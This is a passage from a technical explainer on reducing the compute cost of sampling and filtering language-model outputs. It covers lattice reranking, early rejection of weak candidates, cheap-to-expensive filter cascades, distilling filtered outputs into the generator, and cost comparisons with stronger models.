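4. *Dynamic programming* finds the path with the best score. At each token, the system keeps only the best path that leads there.

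The lattice in the council example, {The / Leeds} council has {rejected / blocked} the {plan / scheme}, contains eight texts of six words each. Scoring them separately means processing 48 words, but the lattice has only nine. Suppose the reranker scores "The" 0.6 and "Leeds" 0.2, "rejected" 0.9 and "blocked" 0.4, and "plan" 0.7 and "scheme" 0.8.

At "council", the system keeps "The" and drops "Leeds", because every continuation adds the same amount to both. At the second "the", it keeps "rejected", and at the end it picks "scheme". This finds the best of eight texts with three comparisons. With ten such choices in a row, the system would need ten comparisons to find the best of 1,024 texts.

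The random choice in the third step makes the method approximate. The number for "scheme" might come from a path through "blocked", although the winning text contains "rejected". Singhal and colleagues reduce this error by repeating the process with eight random masks and keeping the best result. The table shows their results for French-to-English translation:

| Method | Reranker's score for the chosen text | Scoring time |
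|---|---|---|
| Random text from the lattice | 0.605 | |
| EEL, one mask | 0.695 | 0.09 s |
| 32 random texts from the lattice | 0.716 | 0.70 s |
| EEL, eight masks | 0.720 | 0.25 s |
| Every text in the lattice | 0.743 | 17.95 s |

EEL with one mask was about 200 times as fast as scoring every text, and the text it selected gave about two thirds of the possible gain over a random pick. But generating the lattice took another 4.1 seconds, so the whole process was only about five times as fast. Scoring 32 random texts from the lattice was almost as good as EEL with eight masks and added less than half a second. EEL's advantage was larger in some other tasks.

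Singhal and colleagues trained their rerankers to predict translation quality, the accuracy of texts that describe tables, and the number of different nouns in a text. They did not test toxicity or factuality. A toxicity score might suit the method because single words often reveal an insult, but averaging over a long text could hide one slur. Factual accuracy is harder because a claim usually depends on several words together and on outside evidence.

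A safer use of EEL would be to make a shortlist. The system can run the search several times, each time lowering the scores of words it has already used, and then pass the resulting texts to slower, more reliable filters.

### Abandoning weak candidates early

A system can also save compute by not finishing candidates that start badly. If it begins 16 candidates and drops the worse half after a quarter of the text, it generates the equivalent of 16 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.75 = 10 full outputs instead of 16, though it needs additional filter calls.

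Sun and colleagues' *speculative rejection* uses the memory that stands empty at the beginning of generation:

1. The system starts far more candidates than the GPU has room to finish.
2. When the memory is almost full, a reward model scores the unfinished texts.
3. The system drops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half, which frees memory for the others.
4. It repeats this until the remaining texts are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

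The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 responses and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping those that scored below the ideal cut-off, which was known only in hindsight, would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the best response. In their main tests, the method on one GPU reached scores that ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach.

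That comparison is with thousands of candidates, far more than most filtering systems generate. The gain was also smaller for a model that wrote shorter answers, because there was less text to avoid generating. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that a similar method for reasoning tasks cut compute by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without lowering performance.

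Rejecting a candidate before it is finished works fairly well for toxicity, since the rest of a reply rarely makes up for an insult at the start. It is riskier for factual accuracy, which often depends on how the text ends, so a system could wait for each complete paragraph before checking facts.

### Cheap filters before expensive ones

If an output has to pass several filters, an expensive filter needs to see only the candidates that cheaper ones have accepted. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the cost of such a *cascade*:

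cost = *c*₁ + β₁ × *c*₂ + β₁ × β₂ × *c*₃ + …

where *c* is the cost of each check and β is the share of texts that it passes on. In the paper's own cascade for detecting uncertain answers, the first check passed on 42.6% of the cases, and the total cost was about 72% of running every check.

If the filters' verdicts are independent, the cheapest order starts with the lowest value of

cost of the filter ÷ share of candidates that it rejects

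Take the two filters from the end of the previous section. The toxicity filter accepts 88.8% of all candidates and the factuality filter accepts 55%. Suppose they cost 0.02 and 2 generations per call. The ratios are 0.02 ÷ 0.112 = 0.18 and 2 ÷ 0.45 = 4.4, so the toxicity filter goes first. This saves little by itself, because most candidates still need the expensive check. The system saves much more by stopping once a candidate has passed both filters:

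| Procedure | Average cost, in generations |
|---|---|
| Draw 16, run both filters on all | 48.3 |
| Draw 16, check facts only for non-toxic candidates | 44.7 |
| Draw 16, check facts one at a time until one passes | 20.0 |
| Draw and check one at a time until one passes | 5.7 |

The third procedure keeps the speed of parallel generation and usually needs only one or two fact-checks. It can also rank the candidates by a factuality score that takes little compute, then check the highest-ranked ones first.

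Another kind of cascade checks a single requirement with a cheap filter and sends only the unclear cases to an expensive one. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models that return a verdict and its probability. On three of five types of hallucination, a cascade of such models matched or beat the large model gpt-6-sol at 1% to 3% of its cost.

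*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) reports that sending only 10% of outputs to an expensive detector preserved most of the detector's accuracy on a set of summaries.

The savings can also clearly reduce accuracy. The system in *HalluScan* (2026) picks a detector for each query, which lowered the average cost by a factor of about 1.7 but also lowered AUROC from 0.688 to 0.634. AUROC is the probability of ranking a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5, so the system lost more than a quarter of the detector's advantage over guessing. A builder should therefore measure the error rates of the whole cascade.

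Some answers need only a light check or none. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, trained a small program to choose between no check, a light check and solving the problem again from the source for each answer to a question about a company's financial report. The program uses features such as the size of the table, the type of calculation and the generator's stated confidence. With six models, this came close to the accuracy of always solving the problem again and used fewer tokens. In some cases it was more accurate, probably because solving the problem again sometimes changed a correct answer. The system generated only one answer per question, so the study doesn't show how much the method would save with a large candidate set.

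### Training the generator on filtered outputs

A builder can pay for filtering once, then train the generator on the accepted outputs so that it needs fewer candidates later. Wan and colleagues did this with news summaries. They took the outputs of their reranker and of their slower steering method and trained new models on them, together with the human-written summaries. The new models used plain greedy decoding. The table shows results on XSum:

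| Method | Seconds per summary | DAE errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, greedy decoding | 0.39 | 65.4% |
| Reranked beam search | 0.77 | 56.3% |
| Model trained on the reranked summaries | 0.47 | 58.8% |
| Steering | 3.00 | 52.5% |
| Model trained on the steered summaries | 0.49 | 58.0% |

Training a model to imitate steering cut the time needed to a sixth. Training one to imitate reranking, which was already fast, cut the time by only about 40%. Both trained models made more errors than the methods they imitated.

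Wan and colleagues then repeated the process, using each trained model to produce the reranked summaries for training the next. The error rate was 54.0% after two rounds, lower than the original reranker's, and 45.9% after five. Overlap with the human-written summaries fell with each round, and the FactCC score improved only slightly.

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) generated several continuations for each prompt and trained a model on the least toxic one. LLaMa2-7B's expected maximum toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 71.7 to 50.7 when it learned from its own outputs and to 42.7 when the continuations came from several models. Training on randomly chosen continuations from the same two sources left it at 68.1 and 70.5, so the selection caused most of the improvement.

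The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the gain may be smaller on other prompts. In the same study, training on unfiltered answers to ordinary instructions usually made models more toxic. A builder should therefore test the new model for toxicity even if the training was meant to improve something else.

Whether the training pays for itself depends on the number of queries:

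break-even number = one-off cost ÷ (cost per query before − cost per query after)

Suppose the builder generates ten candidates for each of 50,000 training prompts, and filtering a candidate takes a tenth as much compute as generating it. Generating and filtering them all takes as much compute as 50,000 × 10 × 1.1 = 550,000 generations. Training on a text takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so one pass over the 50,000 selected texts adds the equivalent of 150,000 generations, for a total of 700,000.

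| System before training | System after training | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 16 filtered candidates (17.6) | One unfiltered output (1.0) | 42,000 |
| 16 filtered candidates (17.6) | Four filtered candidates (4.4) | 53,000 |
| Drawing until one passes (4.2) | One unfiltered output (1.0) | 217,000 |

The numbers in brackets are the compute used per query, measured in generations. A system that already stops at the first accepted candidate gains much less from training. The calculation assumes that the new system is as reliable as the old one, which is doubtful if the new one no longer uses a filter. The calculation also leaves out labor, the possible loss of variety, and retraining whenever the requirements change.

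### More candidates, more reasoning or a stronger model

The compute for 16 candidates could instead be used for more careful checking, longer reasoning or a larger generator. Montgomery and colleagues compared checking candidates more carefully with generating more of them, using problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. A single answer was right 51.9% of the time. With 32 candidates, picking the one with the highest classifier score gave 60.8% and a majority vote gave 66.6%. A weighted vote, which adds up the classifier scores of candidates with the same answer, gave 68.8%.

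At equal compute, combining votes with the small classifier beat using the verifier that writes out its reasoning, up to about 35 candidates per problem. Beyond that, more candidates brought little improvement, and the verifier became the better use of compute. When compute is limited, it is therefore better to add candidates first, as long as the small classifier is reasonably accurate.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) made a similar comparison on graduate-level science questions. One run of a verifier that checked every step of a solution used about as many tokens as generating 19 more answers. The verifier accepted an answer on 35% of the questions, and 87.6% of those answers were right. When voting answered a similar share of the questions, the results were too uncertain to show which method was better.

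Models can also spend more tokens by criticising and rewriting their own answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared several such methods with drawing more answers and taking a majority vote, using the same number of tokens. No method beat the vote, and those that relied on self-criticism did worse in all 12 comparisons on smaller models, although for a seven-billion-parameter model the difference was only about two points and could have been chance. These models are small, and self-criticism is only one way to use a longer reasoning process, so the comparison would need repeating with a current reasoning model.

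Both studies used questions with short answers, so a program could count how often each answer appeared. Summaries and biographies can't be chosen by a simple vote, so the benefit of generating extra candidates is limited by how well the filter chooses among them.

Whether a stronger generator is a better choice than filtering a small model's outputs depends on its price and accuracy. Suppose it costs ten times as much per output as the small model. The same budget then pays for nine candidates from the small model, with a filter call for each. At the earlier rates, where 20% of candidates are acceptable and the filter accepts 26%, the small system returns an acceptable output 65% of the time, a bad one 29% of the time and nothing otherwise. The stronger model returns more acceptable outputs only if it succeeds on a single attempt more than 65% of the time. If the small system stops at the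 first accepted candidate, its average cost is only about that of four small-model generations, so it may still be the better choice if it is reliable enough.

*PROMISE* (2026) found that a smaller model exploring more candidates with a reranker beat a larger model at equal compute, but the task was recommending products, not writing text. For text, the precision ceiling may prevent a weak generator from ever matching a stronger one, as it did in Stroebl and colleagues' tests of generated programs.

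A builder can also use the stronger model only when the filter rejects the small model's output. This can waste compute if the stronger model fails on the same prompts. *Arbitrage* (2025) examined a system that sent rejected reasoning steps to a larger model. When the system sent 70% of all steps, the larger model failed to improve more than half of them, or about 40% of all steps. The paper's alternative predicts how much the larger model would improve each step and sends only those with a large enough expected gain. The same principle applies to complete answers.
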